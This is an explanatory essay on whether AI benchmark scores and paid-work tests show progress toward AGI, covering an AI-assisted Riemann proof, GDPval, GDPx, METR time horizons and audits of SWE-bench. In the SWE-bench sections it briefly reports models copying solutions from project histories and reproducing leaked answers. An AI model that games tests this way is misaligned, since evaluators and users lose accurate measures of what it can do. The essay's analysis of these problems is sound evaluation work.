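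Understanding the proof will take longer. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard has pointed out that no human fully understands it yet, and Alpöge admits that he doesn't either. A correct proof that nobody understands is less useful to mathematicians, who hoped that solving the problem would give them new methods. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The prize's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the delay isn't evidence against the proof.

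### From theorems to superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes him and explains why others also see the result as a sign of how advanced AI has become. People had named this problem as a test before it was solved. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because they expect a solution to need new mathematics. He had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

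The result comes close, on one problem, to meeting Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, which is to outperform large groups of experts working for ten years. Mathematicians had worked on that problem, the Riemann hypothesis, for 167 years.

Claude didn't work alone. Alpöge spent about six weeks on the project and steered it toward a promising approach, although he says Claude far outpaced him near the end. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If the proof is correct, a human was able to solve the problem without AI, and the case for superhuman ability will depend more on Claude's speed and the large number of other results.

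Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the work. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one valid proof, which a reliable checker can pick out from the failures. Developers can also use the checker during training to reward correct proofs. A model planning a company merger gets one attempt, and nobody knows for years whether the plan was good. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of ability in fields without such a check, and models do worse at work that calls for judgment.

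Selective reporting of successes makes AI's record on unsolved problems look better than it is, though less so than a year ago. In January, a database of attempts at Erdős problems showed success rates of only 1% to 2%, mostly on the easier ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. The fixed list of 68 and OpenAI's count of 4,000 now give some idea of the failures, and AI still fails at most of the open problems people give it. But human experts had failed at all of these problems, so an AI could have a low success rate on them and still be better than any mathematician. Selective reporting is therefore a stronger objection to claims about reliability than to claims about peak ability.

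The strongest objection is that superintelligence means exceeding experts in nearly all fields, and mathematics is only one. Strength in mathematics doesn't guarantee a lead even in programming, a closely related field. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra has a record score of 170 on a maths-only version of Epoch AI's capability index, but scores 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

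Even within mathematics, these tests measure only the ability to solve problems that someone else has posed. Posing problems is also part of the work, and Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it. A benchmark for that ability would need a way to score new questions, but mathematicians can take decades to learn which ones were worth asking.

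## The case for measuring AI by paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so the most direct way to check whether an AI meets the definition is to give it samples of that work and see whether the results are good enough to pay for. New questions in mathematics are hard to score, but a client usually knows within days whether a piece of work was worth paying for.

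Paid work also requires many abilities at once. To prepare a budget, a model has to find the right files, notice that two of them contain conflicting figures, do the arithmetic and lay out the result so that a manager can use it. Failing at any of these can make the budget useless, so the tester doesn't need a theory of which abilities make up intelligence or how to weight them.

Such tests can also give evidence sooner than economic statistics can. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) notes that the internet and smartphones took more than a decade to go from invention to widespread adoption.

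### GDPval and the road to parity

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to sample office work across the American economy. It covers 44 occupations in nine industries that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. The paper estimates that people in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals averaging 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on real work, such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan. Each task takes an expert about seven hours on average. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks.

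The model gets a written request and some reference files and produces a finished document, spreadsheet or set of slides. Experts in the same occupation then compare the result with a professional's version without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

A score of 50% is below parity because ties count in the model's favour. If a model and a professional were equally good and tied 20% of the time, each would win 40% of the comparisons and the model would score 60%.

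Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score, 47.6%, when the benchmark was released in September 2025, according to the blog post *GDPVAL* (2025). GPT-5 scored 38.8%. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% that December, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports. GPT-5.2 won more comparisons than it lost, unless more than 42% were ties. OpenAI described it as the first model to perform at or above the level of human experts, but limited the claim to well-specified tasks.

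Some of this success may be due to how the work looks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) found that the models of that time lagged far behind people when the deliverable was plain text, where they couldn't benefit from good formatting. PDF files, Excel files and other formatted work made up over 80% of the deliverables. Clients value a clear layout, but hurried graders might give it too much weight.

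The graders also disagree with each other. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that human experts agreed only 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks. If every verdict were a simple win or loss and each grader made errors independently, 71% agreement would mean that each grader was right about 82% of the time. A model that deserved to win 90% of its comparisons would then score only about 76%, because random errors pull every score toward 50%. This doesn't cast much doubt on parity, but it makes GDPval a poor way to tell a good model from an excellent one.

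OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, which uses longer projects from fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark is internal, so outsiders can't check the result. The similarly named GDPval-AA v2 is a separate test that the company Artificial Analysis runs on the original GDPval's 220 public tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

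### Whole freelance projects

A seven-hour task with all the necessary files supplied is still only part of most jobs. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI on 240 entire freelance projects in fields that include architecture, game development and video production. They collected most of the projects by paying freelancers on the marketplace Upwork for samples of past work. Each project consists of the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. According to the freelancers' reports, the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took over 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

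Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

The best system, an agent called Manus, produced acceptable work on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Most of these were cheap, so Manus would have earned $1,720 of the projects' total value of $143,991 (1.2%).

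Many of the failures were basic. About 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, such as videos that lasted 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes. The successes included sound effects for a retro game, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, far more than GDPval's graders. But it's easy to agree about an 8-second video, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves. Their scores also date from October 2025, before any of the 2026 models, so they are a poor guide to what current AI can do. Even a score of 100% wouldn't show that AI could do all remote work, because the projects exclude tutoring, team management and other work that requires dealing with people.

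### Harder work, scored by program

Paying people to judge every result is slow and expensive. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead uses programs to score AI agents' work. Experts supplied the tasks from projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. The 1,490 tasks cover 55 fields of computer-based work, and agents do them on a virtual computer with the software that people in each field use.

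In a machining task, for example, the program might first check that the cutting tool won't collide with anything. A collision means a score of zero, however good the rest of the work is. Otherwise, the program measures how accurately the part is cut.

Automatic scoring limits what the exam can include. Sun and colleagues consider "Design an RPG game with monsters" unsuitable because nothing about the result can be checked objectively. They prefer asking the AI to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. Clients pay for original games far more often than for exact copies, so this choice makes the exam less like the market it is meant to represent.

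The best combination in June 2026 was GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex harness, which fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the hardest. The same combination scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of work done by typing commands. Sun and colleagues traced about three quarters of the Claude Opus 4.7 failures they examined to misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. They blame a lack of specialist knowledge more than trouble carrying out the steps.

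OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since set a new record, 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These differences are in partial credit, so they can't be added to the 24.0% pass rate. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) also notes that Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model. The exclusion probably doesn't change the order, since full marks on all nine would have let Fable catch up only if it scored below about 25% on the other 113.

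SemiAnalysis released GDPx on 1 November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the benchmark's 206 tasks come from 14 specialist partners and cover 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance, law and software engineering. In one finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files, as a junior associate would. The default time limit is eight hours.

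Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at release, 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. At release, nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, where partly correct work gets no credit. Safety filters also lower the scores by blocking some requests about cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Those are three of the 11 equally weighted fields, so a model blocked on every task in them could score at most 73%.

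| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | professionals in 44 occupations | 240 projects, mostly from Upwork freelancers | experts' completed projects in 55 fields | 14 specialist partners, 11 fields |
| Scoring | share of comparisons won or tied | share a reasonable client would accept | share of tasks fully passed, mostly by program | share of tasks passed, fields weighted equally |
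| Human comparison | blind, against a professional's version | against the freelancer's paid work | expert's work as the reference | – |
| First best result | 47.6% (September 2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) | 24.0% (June 2026) | 12% (1 November 2026) |
| Later result | 70.9% (December 2025) | – | up 5.2 points in partial credit from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3% (26 November 2026) |

### How parity and 19% can both be true

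GDPval measures whether AI does a task as well as a professional, while GDPx measures whether it meets all of the task's requirements. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and a model and a professional each have an independent 90% chance of meeting each one. A blind comparison would show parity, but each would meet all 20 requirements only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

A low pass rate doesn't show that AI is worse than people unless people have attempted the same tasks under the same conditions. Agents' Last Exam partly meets this condition, because an expert had completed each project before it became a task. However, the experts often had days or weeks, while Sun and colleagues stop each AI run after five hours.

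The tasks are also harder. A GDPval request includes all the necessary information, but finding it is often a large part of a job. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test from Artificial Analysis in which the facts are scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. Weaker models missed whole files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

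Finally, the benchmarks sample different parts of the economy. GDPval draws its occupations from the largest industries, while SemiAnalysis excluded government and real estate. Kan and colleagues call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because they expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few fields. Their choice is better suited to ranking the strongest models than to deciding whether AI meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to *most* valuable work. A score of 19.3% on GDPx doesn't mean that AI can do 19.3% of paid work.

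### What a completed task costs

Employers also care about price. OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.2 did GDPval tasks for less than 1% of what experts cost, but cheap attempts are worth little if most of them fail. The cost per completed task is a more useful measure. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

By a rough calculation from Sun and colleagues' results, three systems with similar pass rates (24.0%, 22.0% and 20.4%) differ by a factor of more than 25 in cost per completed task. Codex with GPT-5.5 cost about $570 to run on the public tasks and passed about 38, or $15 per completed task. Anthropic's Claude Code harness with Fable 5 cost about $2,400 and passed slightly fewer, or about $70 each. The coding tool Cursor with its own model, Composer 2.5, cost $87 and passed about 33, or less than $3 each.

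Fable 5 cost over $31 per task on AA-Briefcase and got about one task in 33 fully correct, so each fully correct task cost more than $1,000. That is still cheap for several weeks of professional work, but the buyer would have to work out which results were correct.

The cost of checking can matter more than the price of the AI. Suppose an employer lets an AI try a $200 project first and hires a freelancer if it fails. With a success rate of 2.5%, the attempt saves an average of $5 in freelancer fees. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators needed 11.4 minutes per judgement, which would cost about $9.50 at $50 an hour, so the employer would lose money even if the AI were free. At a success rate of 24%, the average saving is $48, and the attempt is worthwhile if the AI costs less than about $38.

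Mazeika and colleagues define "autoflation" as the percentage fall in the cost of a fixed set of projects when the buyer always chooses the cheapest acceptable option. For example, three projects might cost $100, $200 and $700 when people do them. If an AI completes the first for $5 and the second for $250, but fails at the third, the buyer uses it only for the first. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $905, so autoflation is 9.5%, although the AI completed two of the three projects.

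Some work has no clear end, because more effort could always improve it. METR uses an expenditure horizon for such work, which is the budget at which AI and human labour buy equal improvement. Its example is NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible.

In a hypothetical example, $1,000 spent on AI cuts NanoGPT's training time by 6%, and each tenfold increase in the budget cuts it by another 2 percentage points. The same $1,000 spent on a human engineer cuts it by only 4%, since most of the money pays for time spent learning the code, but each tenfold increase cuts it by another 4 points.

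| Budget | Improvement from AI | Improvement from human labour |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 6% | 4% |
| $10,000 | 8% | 8% |
| $100,000 | 10% | 12% |

The expenditure horizon here is $10,000, the budget above which the engineer becomes a better buy than the AI. If the price of AI fell tenfold, $100,000 would buy the 12% that previously cost $1 million, and the horizon would rise to $100,000 even though the AI was no more capable. An expenditure horizon therefore helps predict when companies will switch to AI, but a rise in it may reflect cheaper computing as well as better models.

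### AGI as $100 billion in profit

OpenAI and Microsoft had a practical reason to define AGI with a number, because their agreement limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved it. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had defined AGI as AI systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. In October 2025, they agreed that if OpenAI declared it had achieved AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim.

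A profit threshold suits a contract because accountants can measure profit and courts can interpret the accounts, but it is a poor measure of capability. A company with the only AI able to do most office work might collect $300 billion a year and spend $150 billion on computers and staff, for a profit of $150 billion. If a rival then released an equally good system, competition might halve the price. With the same customers and costs, the first company's profit would fall to zero and its customers would save $150 billion a year, although its AI could do the same work as before.

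The threshold can also give a false positive. Apple and Saudi Aramco have each earned more than $100 billion in a year without anything like AGI, and an AI company might do so with a very popular but limited product. The expert panel could consider evidence that a profit figure leaves out, such as performance on a wide range of jobs. But its members would first have to agree on which jobs count and how well a system must do them.

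### Parity without a visible boom

Epoch AI has objected to reading too much into GDPval, because models reached parity with professionals while the economic effects remained small. If AI could match experts in 44 occupations at a hundredth of the price, employers should have rushed to use it.

One reply is that GDPval measured ability correctly and the economic effects will follow, because adoption takes time. GDPx was released less than a year after GPT-5.2's result in December 2025, whereas OpenAI's examples of earlier technologies took more than a decade to spread. A company has to connect the AI to its files, decide who is liable for mistakes and reorganise jobs around it.

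Sun and colleagues instead think the gap between benchmark scores and economic effects exists largely because the benchmarks don't measure sustained performance on real work. GDPval's prompts supply information that an employee would have to find out, so a model that matches people on GDPval doesn't necessarily match them at the job.

These replies lead to different predictions. If slow adoption is the main cause, the economic effects of GPT-5.2's abilities should keep growing for years even if models stop improving. If flawed benchmarks are the main cause, the effects should stay small until models do well on tests such as AA-Briefcase and GDPx, and then grow quickly. AI companies' revenues and field studies of productivity can help test these predictions. The low scores on the harder tests favour the second reply, because they show that current models still fail at much of the work that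 GDPval leaves out. But adoption would take time even with perfect models, so both causes probably contribute.

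## The case against reading benchmark scores as progress toward AGI

Some researchers doubt that benchmark scores show progress toward AGI at all. They make four main arguments, and a person could accept any one and reject the rest. The tests may not measure the abilities they are named after. The tests also contain errors and leaked answers. Developers train their models toward well-known tests. Long-run trends often join results that aren't comparable.

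The arguments don't all imply that AI is weaker than its scores. Some of the errors make models look worse than they are.

### Does a reasoning test measure reasoning?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made an early version of the first argument in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a Sesame Street book about a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues think tests of "visual understanding" or "language understanding" also cover less than their names suggest. Each is a finite set of particular tasks, which researchers tend to choose because the data are easy to get and not because a theory of the ability calls for them. ImageNet, for example, tests whether a program can recognise objects in photographs, but researchers have cited progress on it as progress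 toward general-purpose AI.

Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful. A speech recognition test, for example, can closely resemble the job of transcribing speech. But they object to the claim that any such test measures a general ability.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well researchers justify their benchmarks. They used keyword searches, a language model and human checks to narrow 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language-processing conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Then 29 experts answered a fixed list of questions about them. Of these papers, 78% defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer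 than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

A benchmark may be valid even if its paper offers no evidence that it is, so these figures don't show that half the benchmarks are invalid. The review also stops at 2024, so it doesn't cover ARC-AGI-3, GDPval or METR's time horizons, and it leaves out tests that companies release without peer review.

A more direct check is to compare how different tests rank the same models. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should agree with each other more than a reasoning test agrees with a knowledge test. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight of the benchmarks because they were saturated or had formatting problems. They found that reasoning and knowledge tests ranked models about as similarly to each other as tests of the same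 ability did. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings better than sharing a named ability did.

BBQ is a test of social bias, but Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy scores rank models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly.

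The best reply is that forecasting AGI doesn't require the tests' labels to be right. If most capability tests rank models alike because they all reflect one broad ability, an index that combines many of them still measures that ability, even if "reasoning" is a poor name for what a particular test measures. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for such a dominant general ability.

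That ability may not be the one an AGI needs. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) lists several facets of intelligence, including planning, acquiring new skills and using resources efficiently. He thinks experts reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of AI partly because they emphasise different facets. One group of researchers called GPT-4 an early and incomplete AGI, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun says current systems aren't as smart as a house cat.

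### Broken tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI programming for a time. It has 500 problems from open-source projects. The model gets the code and a description of a bug, and its fix must pass hidden tests that programmers wrote for the original fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details missing from the description. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covers a single bug, but its tests also cover two others.

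OpenAI deliberately audited problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could honestly solve those 82 and all the others were sound, the maximum honest score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark was closer to saturation than it looked.

Leaks, by contrast, raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the description didn't clearly ask for, and correctly noted that the setting came from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark, and all three reproduced some of the problems or solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, including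 the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification code. A model that solved all 31 problems from memory would gain 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks, and the Center for AI Safety adopted it for its public dashboard (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher had judged 200 tasks broken, and human engineers had judged 249 broken. A separate audit, described in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classified 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable.

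The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 to be sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of those were probably easy to pass, because the engineers thought the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks was tests so lax that an incomplete fix could succeed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' histories.

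Even so, broken tasks can't explain the whole rise. A model that scores 23.3% passes 170 tasks. Even if all 170 were sound and the later model passed all 249 broken tasks, the later model must also have passed 338 sound ones, so the pass rate on sound tasks rose from at most 35% to at least 70%. Copying is harder to rule out because it could affect sound tasks too. The audits are therefore a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but a weaker reason to think programming ability hasn't improved.

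### Teaching to the test

A score can become misleading without cheating or leaks. Bean and colleagues point out that when researchers keep trying to raise scores on a popular benchmark, they gradually develop methods that suit that benchmark in particular.

Releasing only the best-scoring version of a model can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions, each with a 50% chance of getting any of 200 questions right, and releases the one with the highest score. That version will usually score about 57% by chance alone, but it would score about 50% on new questions. Nguyen quotes a much harsher critic, who sees little reason to expect intelligence from language models trained through "endless benchmark targeting".

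Claude Opus 5's results fit the milder version of this complaint, because it gained much less on the private puzzle benchmark Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, whose format was already public.

Training toward a test does little harm if the test is a good sample of useful work. A student who practises on hundreds of varied translation exams will probably become a better translator. The harm comes when the practice doesn't transfer to anything else, which means the benchmark was too narrow.

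The choice of tests also affects which model appears best. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 of the company's widely cited index, which combines nine tests and gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a weight of 25% each. Fourteen other tests are now on its "legacy" list, including exams such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond and older versions of tests the index still uses.

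Suppose one model scores 62 in coding and 40 in knowledge work, while another scores 42 and 58, and they tie on everything else. With equal weights, the first model leads by half a point. If knowledge work counted for 30% and coding for 20%, the second would lead by 1.4 points. Real rankings can change in the same way, as they do between the maths and software versions of Epoch AI's capability index.

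When a company's rank changes just after an index is revised, the change may come from the new tests and not from the company's models. There are still good reasons to revise an index. Keeping SWE-Bench Pro, for example, would have rewarded models for copying. Artificial Analysis also publishes its weights, and it now gives 60% of the total weight to tests it lists as private.

### Trends made from pieces that don't fit

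To turn scores into a date for AGI, forecasters often have to combine different kinds of data, such as computing power and time horizons. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked whether the public data allow this. Of the 62 AI systems he selected, only seven had both an estimate of training computing power and a METR time horizon. Most of the closed models had no compute estimate. All 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had one, but METR had measured none of them. A forecast of how time horizons grow with training computing power would therefore rest on seven models.

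Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his collection (73%) came from METR. An unusual feature of METR's tasks could affect all 52, so they aren't independent confirmations.

His third check was whether two versions of a benchmark share a scale. He took the seven models that METR had measured on both its original tasks and TH1.1, and fitted a straight line:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

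If β is 1, the new version multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. If β is above 1, it multiplies longer horizons by larger factors, so the same models seem to improve faster. Costa found a β of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old tasks counts as about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. Dividing the old doubling time of 109 days by 1.206 gives 90 days, almost exactly the 89 that METR reported for TH1.1. This suggests that the change of tasks explains nearly all of that particular speed-up, although the agreement isn't independent evidence because both numbers rely on METR's estimates.

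For tests scored in percentages, the result can depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. If two models score 80% and 90% on an old exam, and 50% and 69% on a harder new one, the gap in percentage points almost doubles, from 10 to 19, so β is 1.9. In log odds, the gap is nearly the same on both exams, so β is about 1. When Costa compared the exam MMLU with its successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 in log odds but 1.31 in percentage points.

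Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and its results need some caution. The 62 systems are a hand-picked sample, so the 73% describes his collection, not all the evidence on AI progress. With so few models, his comparisons could reliably detect only slopes that differed from 1 by about 25% or more. The estimated slope for METR's tasks differs from 1 by less than that, and its interval only just excludes 1.

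METR also has a good answer to part of the criticism. It re-estimated older models on TH1.1, so its 89-day trend uses one set of tasks. It extrapolates from release dates, so it doesn't need compute estimates, and Costa agrees that such a forecast can be useful without them. The criticism applies more to forecasts based on computing power and to long series such as the one from GPT-2 to Astra, which combines three versions of METR's test.

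### How far the general replies go

Defenders of benchmarks often argue that many imperfect ones rise together. This answers the argument from errors well, because a faulty answer key in one test can't raise the scores on dozens of others. The trend also depends less on METR, since Epoch AI's index combines tests from many groups. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend comparing several imperfect signals rather than relying on one definitive measure.

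But test scores can rise together and still leave out something important. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both grow with age, but shoe size doesn't measure vocabulary. GPT-5 did far better overall than GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-part test, but it still scored close to zero for storing long-term memories. A shared rise also doesn't rule out leaked test questions or training toward the tests, because both could raise scores on many public benchmarks at once.

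Keeping test questions private deals with leaks more directly. Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose steeply even though nearly all of its problems are private. Privacy protects less well against practice on similar material, as the Witness results suggest. To limit this, Sarma and colleagues want organisations outside the leading AI companies to keep developing new tests, including some that generate their questions only when run.

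Models have also quickly beaten the sceptics' own hard tests. They took only about six months to beat ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet and his colleagues designed to make memorised knowledge nearly useless. It is now hard to argue that models succeed only by recalling what they have seen.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't refute Raji and colleagues, because it is also a finite set of particular tasks. No score could refute them, since their argument would apply equally well if a true AGI took the tests. The argument therefore limits what a score can prove but gives no reason to expect slow progress.

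None of these replies shows that two versions of a test share a scale. Showing this requires testing more of the same models on both versions. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch between two versions of METR's tasks would take about 31 models, and he had seven.

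## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

On METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeds about half the time at jobs that would take a person a work week. Inside OpenAI, agents succeed a little less than half the time at jobs that would take a person two to four hours. The main disagreement between people who expect AGI soon and people who don't is whether this gap will close.

People who extrapolate from benchmarks expect AI's performance on real work to lag its benchmark performance by a roughly constant factor. On this view, the length of the jobs employers can give an AI doubles about as often as METR's time horizon, which eventually leads to more finished work. Sceptics expect the lag to grow. Lee says it might because real jobs often depend on other jobs and people, the goals can change halfway through, and people may disagree at the end about whether the work was good. Benchmarks mostly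 leave out these complications, which matter more as jobs get longer.

A growing lag would matter much more than a large but constant one. If the horizon for real work is 32 times shorter than the benchmark horizon and both double every 3.6 months, real work reaches each milestone 18 months after the benchmark does. If the horizon for real work instead doubles half as often, the gap grows from 32-fold to about 180-fold in 18 months.

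### Timing developers with and without AI

The most direct test is to randomise when people may use AI. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a trial that did this with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on their own projects with the AI tools of early 2025. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

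The slowdown result is now out of date. The best models of early 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour, and the developers in the trial knew their projects so well that an AI assistant could add little. The trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a follow-up from February 2026. METR now thinks newer models speed developers up materially, but considers this kind of trial unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up and didn't want to do it by hand.

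A trial can miss a large effect if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. With AI, five of them take 20 minutes and the other five still take an hour, so AI cuts her total from ten hours to under seven. If she keeps the five faster tasks out of the trial, it finds no effect.

Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. If three jobs take 45 minutes each by hand and an hour each with an agent, a developer who runs three agents together finishes in an hour instead of two and a quarter, even though each job takes a third longer. Both problems make AI look less useful than it is, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data show, but can't say by how much.

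### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A coding benchmark counts any solution that passes the tests as a success. In an open-source project, a maintainer also has to decide whether to merge the solution into the shared code, and will have to maintain it afterwards. According to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), a brief summary of METR's work, METR found in March 2026 that human maintainers rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that had passed the tests, citing poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions. At that rate, a model that passes 80% of the problems would produce acceptable code for only about 40%.

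Halving every score doesn't slow the trend, since a model that goes from 40% to 80% on the tests still doubles its accepted work, from 20% to 40%. But it can drastically shorten a time horizon. If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, a model that passed nearly every test would still have less than 50% of its work accepted, so its 50% time horizon would be zero. Presumably they reject a smaller share of one-line fixes than of large changes, so the real effect is smaller.

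The result also slightly understates what the models can do. A human contributor whose code breaks a naming convention usually gets a comment and a second try, and an agent could fix that sort of problem in seconds. Automated tests can also wrongly reject solutions as well as wrongly accept them, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that reject correct solutions.

### The jobs that OpenAI gives its own agents

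AI companies can watch their agents do real work every day, and OpenAI has published the most detailed results. The method it described in September uses an AI classifier to estimate how long each task researchers gave to agents would have taken a person, and to judge whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI excludes tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably removes some of the messiest work. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

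In its November update, OpenAI estimates that the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rates vary widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same update, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Its rows include both broad categories and single kinds of task.

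| Type of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

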